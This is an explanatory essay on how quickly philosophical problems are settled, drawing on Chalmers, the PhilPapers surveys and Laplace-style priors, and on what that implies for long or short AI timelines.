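# The chance of solving philosophy in a given time, and the case for long or short AI timelines

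## What would it mean to solve philosophy, and what has that to do with AI timelines?

Philosophers work on questions such as what consciousness is, which choices are rational, and whether anything is right or wrong regardless of what people think. Many of these questions have been open for centuries. An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Some people believe that nobody can build AI with general human abilities until someone answers a particular philosophical question, which would put such AI far off. Others believe that engineers can build it without help from philosophy, and that the outcome may be bad if they do so too early. Both beliefs depend on how fast philosophy progresses, which is hard to estimate without first defining what would count as a solution.

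### What makes a problem philosophical

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of their subject, but people who write about it in connection with AI often use a practical one, in which a problem is philosophical if people have no usable, explicitly understood method for answering it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gave an early version in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions for which they have no other established methodology. He contrasts it with mathematics, where someone who doubts a theorem can ask for the proof and check it. In philosophy, he thinks, there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that would settle every dispute.

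Several readers who replied to Dai had similar ideas about how philosophy relates to science. One described philosophy as the parent discipline, from which narrower fields such as physics split off once people understand the subject well enough. Another said philosophers are good at posing questions and at separating out pieces small enough for a science to work on, but bad at finding answers. On either account, a question leaves philosophy when someone finds a method for answering it, so the questions that remain are almost bound to be hard. The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects this contrast between philosophy and science. He regards philosophy as one more science, whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from each other.

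Three examples will recur.

- Consciousness. Neuroscientists can trace what happens in a brain when someone sees red, but it remains unclear why any experience accompanies the process. David Chalmers, whom Clearer Thinking, a podcast, credits with formulating it, named this the "hard problem".
- Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1 million in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. Should you take one box or both?
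- Moral facts. "Pointless torture is wrong" may be true whatever anyone feels about it, or true only because of what people would value under ideal conditions, or not the kind of sentence that can be true at all.

Newcomb's problem shows the lack of a method most plainly, because both sides can do the arithmetic. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*. People who take one box receive $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and people who take both receive $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000, so one-boxers do better on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005. Two-boxers accept that calculation but deny that it is the relevant one, because the money is already in the boxes or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. The dispute is over which calculation a rational person should use, and neither further calculation nor experiment can settle it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the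 pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog treats the fact that such questions don't need experiments as a reason to expect AI to make quick progress on them, but it also removes the usual way of finding out who is wrong.

### Four senses of "solved"

When someone gives the chance that a philosophical problem will be solved by some date, "solved" can mean at least four things:

- Experts agree: nearly all specialists accept the same answer.
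- Someone has the right answer, whether or not others accept it.
- The answer is good enough to act on, for some particular purpose.
- A method exists that would yield the answer if people applied it.

Experts can agree on a wrong answer while a lone dissenter has the right one. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory in between, and ask her how likely it is that the coin fell heads. The blogger's answer is one third, and the main rival answer is one half. If one third is correct, at least one person has the right answer to a problem on which experts remain divided. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may go on revising its output indefinitely. Its current output may already be right, but an onlooker can't tell whether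 another revision is coming.

Some philosophical questions may also have no right answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in his own name, gives the example of medical experiments on pigs. It isn't clear to him that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case, though people may care a good deal which way it goes. We can still ask whether an answer to such a question is good enough to act on, even if no answer is the right one.

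The choice of sense can move a probability from one end of the scale to the other. Take the chance that Newcomb's problem will be solved by 2036, and a forecaster who is 90 percent sure that one of the two choices is right. If "solved" means that someone has the right answer, the forecaster should give about 90 percent, and could give the same figure for today, since there are only two choices and each has had defenders for decades. If it means that nine specialists in ten agree, the same person might give 3 percent. A method that settled the question would probably bring agreement with it before long, while agreement can come about without a method, so the figure for a method should be lower again, perhaps 2 percent. (Only the 90 percent follows from anything; the other figures are there for illustration.)

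What counts as "good enough to act on" depends on who is acting. Most people will never meet such a predictor and can leave the question open. But AI systems could often meet something like one when they bargain with other systems that can predict them. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a wrong approach to decision theory, the study of rational choice, could have catastrophic effects in conflicts and negotiations.

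### One problem, the problems that matter, and metaphilosophy

Which questions must be solved matters as much as what counts as solving them. Newcomb's problem is only one question, and the list that people consider important for AI is longer. Carlsmith names consciousness, decision theory, metaethics (the study of whether there are moral facts and what they would be), and moral patienthood (which beings count morally for their own sake). If five questions each had an independent 50 percent chance of being solved by some date, the chance of solving all five by then would be one in 32, or about 3 percent. Real questions are related, and an answer about moral facts would help with several of the others, so the true chance would be higher. It still could not exceed the chance of solving the hardest question on the list.

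"Every problem that matters" is ambiguous because it leaves open what the answers must achieve. In reply to Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), a reader suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough to have a pretty good future, even if resolving them fully, so as to have the best possible future, is very hard or impossible. Dai granted a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it.

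Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning reaches, or fails to reach, correct answers. For Dai, solving it would mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. He argues that people made little progress when they used philosophy on scientific questions one at a time, and did much better once they had used it to work out a scientific method, so the same approach might work on philosophy itself. A solution to metaphilosophy would be a method for the whole class of philosophical problems, including those nobody has thought of yet, and it could exist before anyone had applied it to any of them.

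It is less clear how anyone would recognise the achievement. A reader raised this with Dai and suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, comparing them with each other and with human reasoning set aside for testing, and gaining confidence if the models keep agreeing as they improve. Dai answered that this could easily miss an error, because the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody would know to test. Solving metaphilosophy is also, as he concedes elsewhere, a philosophical problem, so whatever makes philosophy slow presumably slows this too.

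A probability that philosophy will be "solved" needs to specify what "solved" means, which questions it covers, and by what date. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at maybe 60 percent that people could, in principle, make AIs able to find the correct answers to the moral questions that matter. Here "solved" means answered correctly, and the scope is roughly the important moral questions. But the estimate has no date, as the blogger acknowledges, so it cannot be compared with an AI timeline.

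### AI timelines and what they forecast

An AI timeline is best given as a probability for each date, and it is only as clear as the event it forecasts. The usual event is artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters sharpen that phrase in different ways. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), takes AGI to be AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), forecasts "transformative AI" and collects other people's medians, the dates by which they think the event as likely as not to have happened. Set side by side with their definitions, the medians look like this:

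| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were hostile, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
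| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Some of the fifteen years of disagreement is about words rather than AI, which a reader could not tell without the middle column. Ord's milestone is well beyond Alexander's, so the two may disagree by less than four years. Kokotajlo and Alexander really do differ, because Kokotajlo's bar is higher and his date is earlier. Other milestones are lower still. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses an "automated coder", an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. Someone could expect that soon and AGI much later. At the lowest end, Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued existing systems already count as AGI.

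*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* recommends choosing an event that is useful to know about, easy to forecast, and perhaps determined only by the AI's own properties. Ord deliberately chose an event that doesn't meet the last criterion, because he wants to know the date by which work on AI risk must have had its effect, and that depends on what AI is doing to the world. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that his milestones were vague, Ord agreed, added that they could be reached at different times, and said he knew of no precise definitions that would serve the same purpose.

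Even when the event is defined, a median leaves out most of a forecast. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that the event will have happened by then. His range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's range runs from 3 years to 100. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he suggested that "we don't know" is a better one-line summary than any year.

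The meanings of "short" and "long" have also shifted, as Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in April 2025. Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she recalls, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30, and concluded that preparing for it was a waste of time. In 2016 one author wrote 8,500 words defending a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Ord, reporting Toner's point, writes that many staunch proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the range the short camp used to give. His example of a long timeline is Erdil's estimate of 2045.

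A commenter on a forum post about Toner's essay objected that this describes people in tech circles. Shortly before, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon take over their jobs, and answered "not in our lifetimes". That is only one room, but the caution seems fair, because the people whose timelines have shortened are mostly those who follow AI closely, and they could all be wrong in the same way. The change still matters a great deal for the comparison with philosophy, because twenty years is now a long AI timeline but is short compared with how long philosophical problems last.

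### Two links between the subjects

Philosophy could affect AI timelines if building AGI requires it. The physicist David Deutsch holds that programmers will not produce AGI until someone makes a philosophical breakthrough about how minds create knowledge. If he is right, the chance of AGI by a given date cannot be higher than the chance of the breakthrough by that date. Someone who is certain he is right and gives the breakthrough a 10 percent chance by 2040 can give AGI at most 10 percent by then. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance he is right, and who would give AGI a 60 percent chance by 2040 if there were no such requirement, can go as high as 35 percent (half of 10 plus half of 60).

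Philosophy could instead be something that a good outcome requires. In what Dai calls the argument from philosophical difficulty, a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and people may not manage it in time. The argument affects when AGI should come and how much a delay would be worth, but it gives no reason to change a forecast of when AGI will come, unless it persuades enough people to slow down.

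If AGI requires a philosophical breakthrough, as Deutsch claims, slow progress in philosophy means more time before AGI arrives. Otherwise, it means that AGI will arrive with philosophical questions still open. A person can consistently accept Deutsch's claim, Dai's, both or neither. The arrival of AGI without a breakthrough would refute Deutsch's claim but not Dai's argument.

The two claims also involve different problems and different senses of "solved". Deutsch's requires one theory of knowledge, which only a few builders need to get right, and the rest of the profession could go on disagreeing. Dai's covers ethics, decision theory and much else, and requires either answers good enough to act on or a trustworthy method for finding them. Neither claim strictly requires experts to agree, but agreement is the easiest thing for outsiders to measure. Chalmers uses this measure when he argues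 that philosophers have not converged to any great extent on the big questions of their field.

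## How quickly have philosophical problems been settled so far?

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, takes it as obvious that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. His thesis is that the big questions of philosophy have seen no "large collective convergence to the truth", and he defines the terms to make this testable in principle. The big questions of a period are the ones that people in the field regarded as big when it began, such as how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god, and whether anyone has free will. Convergence is the increase in agreement, over the period, on the answer that is dominant at the end. It counts as large if it matches the convergence on the big questions of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the same years, so philosophy could fall well short of this standard and still make some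 progress.

### The argument for slow progress

Chalmers argues that philosophers have not converged to any large extent on answers to the big questions, and so have not converged to any large extent on the true answers.

The second premise could be false, though it sounds trivial. "Large" here means "as large as in science", and scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers converged weakly on truths. Chalmers thinks this is implausible as long as scientists who agree are at least as likely to be right as philosophers who agree. One might object that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false. He replies that if each question is a choice between a few broad options, scientists can agree on the right family of theories even when they get the details wrong.

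The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and Chalmers concedes that nobody has all the data needed to test it. A proper test would require surveys of philosophers at regular intervals in the past, such as 1809 and 1909, along with matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Respondents would name the big questions of their time, then answer both those and the ones earlier generations had considered big. He predicts that the surveys would show much less convergence in philosophy than in the other fields.

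Without them, he compares two lists. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved around ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. The comparison probably makes mathematics look better than it should, because Hilbert was choosing research problems for specialists while Russell was introducing general readers to questions that had already lasted for centuries. Philosophers might have settled more of the technical puzzles they were working on in 1912, but the difference between ten and none is still large.

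Chalmers traces the lack of agreement to philosophy's methods. Mathematicians begin with axioms and scientists with observations, and anyone who rejects these has to give up a great deal. A philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. They deny it and repair their own view, so the argument usually leads to more sophisticated disagreement. He thinks this also explains why the new methods of the past century, including formal logic, experiments on people's judgments and the use of neuroscience, have not produced agreement on the big questions. For example, drawing a conclusion about consciousness from a brain scan requires a further premise, which tends to be as controversial as the conclusion.

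### Two surveys, eleven years apart

Chalmers and the philosopher David Bourget have run two surveys that come closest to the kind Chalmers wants. In November 2009 they put thirty multiple-choice questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, and about 47 percent replied. The departments leaned heavily towards analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. Only one answer, that there is an external world and we are not hopelessly ignorant of it, had more than 80 percent support. On 23 of the thirty questions, the leading answer had less than 60 percent.

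Measuring convergence takes more than one survey, because convergence is a change in agreement over time. Bourget and Chalmers repeated their 2009 survey in the autumn of 2020, with a hundred questions and a wider group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. To measure change, they used only the 2,407 philosophers at a hundred departments similar to those surveyed in 2009, of whom 648 (27 percent) took part. They also looked separately at the people who had answered both surveys.

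PhilPapers, the online philosophy index behind the surveys, reports change as a "swing". For each survey, it takes the share of respondents who chose an answer and subtracts the average share across all answers to that question. The swing is the change in that difference between 2009 and 2020. Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, had 56.4 percent in 2009 and its rival had 27.7 percent, which put moral realism about 14.4 points above the average. In 2020 it was about 17.1 points above, a swing of 2.7 points. Raw shares are less reliable here because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse a combination of views, which took votes from each individual view.

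Chalmers names eight of the thirty as big questions of the past. For each, the table shows the most popular answer in 2009 and its support at comparable departments in both years.

| Question | Leading answer in 2009 | 2009 | 2020 | Swing, comparable departments | Swing, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 81.6% | 83.2% | +1.3 | −2.1 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% | +1.8 | −1.0 |
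| Free will | Compatibilism: we can be free even if physical causes determine what we do | 59.1% | 62.8% | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| Mind | Physicalism: the mind is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Moral facts | Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Nature of philosophy | Naturalism: philosophy is continuous with science | 49.8% | 43.2% | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Source of knowledge | Empiricism: knowledge comes from experience | 35.0% | 33.0% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
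| Right action | Deontology: duties, and not only results, make acts right | 25.9% | 22.5% | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Opinion on Newcomb's problem hardly changed. The share of two-boxers went from 31.4 to 31.2 percent and the share of one-boxers from 21.3 to 20.1 percent. In both years, nearly half the respondents gave neither answer.

Among those who answered twice, most net swings on the full list were under two points. This fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, though a small net swing could also hide people changing in opposite directions. Opinion within departments sometimes shifted when individuals' views did not, and much of that difference came from younger staff who had not taken part in 2009. If opinion changes largely as one generation replaces another, it can't change very fast.

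### The rate, and how little it rests on

The swing towards the leading answer, averaged over the eight questions, was 0.7 points in eleven years at comparable departments and half a point among the people who answered twice. The average leading answer had about 55 percent support in 2020. If agreement means 90 percent support, reaching it at 0.7 points every eleven years would take more than five centuries. For individual questions, extending the raw figures in a straight line brings compatibilism to 90 percent around 2100 and physicalism around 2420, while the leading answers in the last three rows of the table are losing support and would never reach it.

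Before the second survey, Chalmers guessed that the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 might have risen by 10 to 20 percent by 2009. If he meant percentage points, that is a rise of 0.5 to 1 point per decade. The survey average is also in this range, though that may well be luck.

Two surveys eleven years apart are a weak basis for estimating any such rate. Even if the respondents were random samples, chance alone could move a typical answer by four or five points between the surveys, and every change in the table is smaller than that. The average of the eight changes is less affected by chance, but it still can't easily rule out a true gain of about two points. At two points every eleven years, agreement would still be nearly two centuries away. But the respondents were not random samples, and the fall in the response rate from 47 to 27 percent could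 have changed who answered.

The wording and order of survey questions can affect answers more than a decade of argument does. One question asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In 2020, among respondents who gave a definite answer, the share who would divert it differed by nearly 12 points depending on whether they had already seen a companion case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Most other pairs of questions showed no such effect. But the companion case was new in 2020, so it may account for some of the largest shift among people who answered both surveys, a move of 5.9 points against diverting the trolley.

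Progress may also not be linear. Chalmers allows that philosophers could be on a curve where major progress becomes possible only past a certain point. If agreement tends to arrive suddenly, after a new method or idea, then eleven years with little change are weak evidence about the next hundred. Estimating the probability of a solution by a given date from a rate like this requires further assumptions about how progress changes over time.

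The figures also depend on who counts as an expert. Chalmers gives the existence of God as a question on which there seems to have been major convergence towards atheism. But in 2020, among those who chose either theism or atheism, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, against 17 percent of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to choose that specialism, so this is poor evidence about whether theism is true. It does mean that philosophers as a whole could agree on a question even if the specialists who work on it don't.

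Even the standard example of a settled point in philosophy, that knowledge is not just justified true belief, may not be settled. Many philosophers once accepted that definition, until Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Chalmers lists the rejection of the definition among the smaller theses on which philosophers have largely converged, and he thinks they are especially good at agreeing that some specific view is wrong. Yet about 24 percent of the thousand or so who answered a survey question about it in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the old definition.

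### Problems that leave philosophy

The questions of physics left philosophy once someone found a method for answering them, and those of psychology, logic, linguistics and economics did the same later. If questions leave philosophy in this way, philosophers will always appear stuck, however much they achieve. Chalmers says this is the most popular explanation among philosophers for the field's slow progress, and he thinks it is partly right.

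Chalmers's definition of a big question partly answers the objection. Questions qualify by their importance at the start of the period, so a problem that philosophers thought big in 1809 or 1909 stays on the list even if psychologists have since taken it over. The period starts after physics had separated from philosophy, and he judges that the sciences that separated later have resolved too small a share of the list to bring philosophy close to the hard sciences. Psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. A science of consciousness is now developing, but it has not brought agreement on its largest question either.

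He adds that the objection may explain why the problems called "philosophical" are unsolved as a group, but it doesn't explain why free will is still in the group and planetary motion isn't. Unless that is luck, the remaining questions are harder to agree on because of something about them or about human minds.

Wei Dai has suggested that the problems that left philosophy differ from those that remain because people could check the answers. Anyone with a telescope can test an astronomer's prediction of where a planet will be next month, but there is no such test for Newcomb's problem. If Dai is right, counting the problems that left would raise the average success rate and make it a worse guide to those that remain. The old problems of physics show how fast people can make progress once they have a test, but finding a test is the hard part for the remaining problems.

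### The optimists' count

Some philosophers think the pessimists judge progress by the wrong things. Stoljar (2017), in *Philosophical Progress*, calls the belief that philosophy makes no progress a big mistake, and traces it to confusion about what philosophical problems are and what it takes to solve them. In a short version of the case on OUPblog, he separates the topics of philosophy from the questions people ask about them. The relation of mind and body has been a topic since antiquity, but the questions about it change with what people know. Researchers in every field disagree about the questions they are working on now, so the fair test of philosophy's progress is what became of its earlier questions.

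Stoljar offers two examples from about 1960. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how words can have meaning if behaviour must determine what they mean but doesn't. According to Stoljar, philosophers and cognitive scientists now agree that behaviour doesn't have to determine meaning, so that question is solved. Philosophers of history asked how one historical event can cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others later resolved that question by developing accounts of causation that tied it less closely to laws.

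On this way of counting, philosophers settle questions in decades, perhaps at a rate similar to that of researchers in other subjects. But in both examples, two assumptions conflict with something everyone believes, and the solution is to drop one of the assumptions. This is progress, and it resembles the ruling out of specific views that Chalmers already credits to philosophy, but it leaves open where meaning comes from. Solving an earlier question may help very little if someone needs a positive answer, such as which creatures are conscious.

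Both men can be right, because they are measuring different things. Chalmers accepts Williamson's remark that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924, but he thinks most of that knowledge concerns smaller questions, the failure of particular theories, and how one view commits you to another. Philosophers are similarly divided over how much progress there is in their subject. In a 2020 survey, 47 percent said a little, 42 percent said a lot, and 4 percent said none.

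### Questions that may be beyond us

The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen have a bleaker explanation of the record, that humans are not clever enough to answer the big questions. As Chalmers reports it, van Inwagen supposes that some level of intelligence would be enough, and argues that humans are probably below it. If they were far above it, they would have made more progress by now, and it would be a coincidence if they had only just reached it.

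Chalmers doubts the second step, because humans seem to be only just good enough at science and mathematics too, yet they have answered a vast range of questions in those fields. Perhaps there is a threshold of ability beyond which a great many questions can be answered over time, and humans are at it. He regards it as an open question whether philosophical questions are among them. He thinks someone who knew all the fundamental facts about the world and reasoned perfectly could work out the philosophical truths, but this doesn't show that any human can.

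The historical record can't show whether philosophical questions are merely very hard or beyond human ability, because in either case we should expect centuries of argument and little agreement. On Chalmers's more hopeful possibility, people may eventually answer them with continued work, but if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, no amount of time will be enough for minds like ours. Chalmers points out that we might still be able to improve human intelligence, or to build artificial beings cleverer than people, who could build others cleverer still, until some of them could answer the questions.

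### Is agreement the right thing to measure?

All these rates measure progress by agreement. *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?*, a 2023 post from the philosophy blog Daily Nous, suggests that philosophers may be taking preliminary steps towards answers they will later agree on, just as builders make progress on a house before any wall goes up. The post also notes that people know which steps come first in building a house because they have built many, whereas they have so little experience of answering big philosophical questions that they can't be confident their steps lead to an answer. Survey results could therefore look the same whether a century of work laid useful groundwork or was wasted.

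Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, goes further and asks whether a flourishing philosophical community would agree at all. She imagines two active communities, each as large and long-lived as you like. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the fundamental questions and argues only over details. In the other, people defend every possible answer, and each generation overturns the assumptions of the last. Helton finds it obvious that the first community falls short of the ideal in some way, while the second might not.

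She doubts that this reaction is just a preference for what philosophers are used to, because people don't prefer the familiar in every area. Many longed for powered flight, for example, when it was still a fantasy. Some philosophers don't share her reaction, so she also argues that it is hard to imagine how an ideal community with anything like present methods could reach agreement. She concludes that either agreement is at odds with philosophical progress, or current methods are so crude that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge, in which case philosophy is roughly where the study of nature was before science began.

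The first option seems weaker. She doesn't say why the first community agrees, so it is natural to suspect dogma or social pressure. If its members had found arguments as compelling as mathematical proofs, their agreement would look much less like a defect. The second option is more troubling for forecasting. It implies that the slow drift in the surveys doesn't help predict when the questions will be answered, because present methods will never answer them and progress depends on finding better ones.

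Chalmers counts better arguments, new ideas and a clearer view of the options as progress, as well as agreement. He cares about agreement because a community whose experts are seriously divided can't be said to know the answer collectively, even if some of its members do. In 2020, 56 percent of philosophers surveyed named understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42 percent named truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Understanding can grow without agreement, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know what to do.

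### More philosophers, narrower questions

Philosophers now divide problems among specialists, much as scientists do. Someone who thinks an act's consequences make it right or wrong, for example, has to ask which consequences count, what makes a life go well, and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Separate groups of specialists may work on each question. Lewis Ross, in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), thinks this risks being absurd. Dividing up a problem makes sense if people then rely on each other's results, and philosophers are notoriously unwilling to do so. Thousands of papers appear on ever smaller questions, and most of them seem to add to the disagreement. Schliesser (2024), in *Synthetic Philosophy*, likewise holds that advanced specialisation brings lasting political and epistemic difficulties. If they are right, having more philosophers would not necessarily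 settle problems faster.

Ross is nonetheless somewhat more optimistic. He suggests looking for progress in the small research communities within philosophy instead of in the whole profession, and he rejects extreme pessimism about relying on what other philosophers have found. In a sense, then, many big questions may already have answers. This is close to saying that someone has the right answer, except that a group has it instead of one person. Suppose five communities of equal size hold five incompatible theories of right action, and one of the theories is true. Competent people are developing the correct answer, but four-fifths of the specialists are wrong, and an outsider has no agreed way to tell which community to believe.

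## How can one calculate the chance of solving a problem by a given date?

Surveys can show how fast philosophers are converging, but to calculate the chance of solving a problem by a given date, a forecaster needs a rule for turning a record of failed attempts into a probability. The simplest rules need only how long people have tried to solve the problem or how much work they have done on it.

These rules work only if people can recognise success, so in the calculations below "solved" means that nearly all specialists accept the same answer.

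As examples, we can take two problems and calculate the chance of solving each in the twenty years to 2046. Philosophers have argued for some 2,400 years about what makes an act right. Newcomb's problem was first published only 57 years ago, in 1969.

### Counting years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *N* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

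For an unsolved problem, each year is a trial and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). To cover a longer period of *T* years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *T*)/(*n* + *T* + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of failing in all *T* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *T* + 1), so the chance of success within *T* years is *T*/(*n* + *T* + 1).

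The question of what makes an act right has a 20/2,421 chance of being solved in the next 20 years, or about 0.8 percent. Newcomb's problem has a 20/78 chance, or about 26 percent. The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next short period, given no success so far. It is currently 1 in 2,402 a year for the question about right acts and 1 in 59 a year for Newcomb's problem, and both rates fall with each further year of failure.

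Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the same rule to AGI, by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so by 2020 they had failed for 64 years, and the rule gives a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036, or 20 percent. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule starts from an absurd position. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would be 99 percent. (For a problem that has already been open for decades, switching from years to months makes almost no difference.)

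The trouble is the assumption that every value of the unknown chance is equally likely. It implies only a 1 percent probability that the annual chance of success is below 1 in 100, though most people would put it there for a hard research problem. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* makes a similar point about a different question, arguing that someone who is wildly uncertain should spread belief more evenly over orders of magnitude in the odds.

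Davidson repairs Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and how quickly to lower the estimate as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, and each year of failure adds 1 to the denominator, as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success within *T* years after *n* years of failure is *T*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *T*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

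Davidson chose *N* for AGI by taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out. He considered several sets of cases, called reference classes. One consisted of ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to build, and his eleven examples took a median of 75 years. These were all successes, so he adjusted for the failures the list left out. He settled on values of *N* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice, which cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 percent to 4 percent. After averaging in versions that count researchers or computing power instead of years, he arrived at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. He deliberately ignored evidence about what AI systems can do, so these figures are a starting point to be combined with that evidence.

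With *N* at 300, the chance of settling Newcomb's problem by 2046 drops from 26 percent to 5 percent. It is 11 percent with *N* at 100 and 2 percent at 1,000. For the 2,400-year-old question, the chance drops only from 0.8 percent to 0.7 percent, because the initial guess has almost no influence after so many failures. The initial guess therefore needs much more care for a recent problem than for an ancient one.

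A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a short explanation of Davidson's framework, objected that talking about a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense. Davidson's reasonable reply is that the forecaster can ignore trials and think directly about how long the whole project will take. An *N* of 300 means believing that a problem like this has an even chance of lasting about 300 years. The objection is harder to answer for the starting date. Newcomb's problem appeared in 1969, but it grew out of older questions about rational choice, and an earlier start would lower the estimated chance of solving it.

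### Counting work

A year in which a thousand philosophers work on a problem should probably count for more than a year in which ten do. One could therefore treat each year of work by one researcher as a trial. If philosophers have done *W* such years of work on a problem so far, and will have done *W′* by 2046, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 − *W*/*W′* that they will solve it by then.

Suppose the total work on a problem grows by 3 percent a year. In twenty years it will multiply by e^0.6, or about 1.82, so the chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent. The problem's age doesn't affect this chance, so a question that Socrates discussed has the same chance as one from last year, provided that total work on both is growing at the same rate. The hazard rate stays at 3 percent a year for as long as the growth continues.

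The result is high because exponential growth makes the distant past almost irrelevant. If work on a problem has always grown by 3 percent a year, all past work on it equals about 33 years at today's pace, and half of it was done in the last 23 years. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's study, applied similar reasoning to people who wonder when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live during the last doubling before then.

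The 3 percent is only an illustration. Davidson uses 4.3 percent a year for growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, but philosophy may have grown more slowly than the sciences. The number of philosophers can't have grown at 3 percent a year for 2,400 years, since even one philosopher in Plato's time would then have become about 10^31 today. If the number was constant until 1926 and has grown by 3 percent a year since, past work on the question of right action equals about 146 years of work at today's pace, and the chance of settling it by 2046 falls from 45 percent to 16 percent. If the number had never grown, counting work would give the same 0.8 percent chance as counting years.

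Davidson makes a similar adjustment when he considers the idea that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. He weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years.

Work on a recent problem starts from zero, so total work grows at a faster rate than annual work. If philosophers began work on Newcomb's problem in 1969 and did 3 percent more each year, the chance of settling it by 2046 would be 50 percent.

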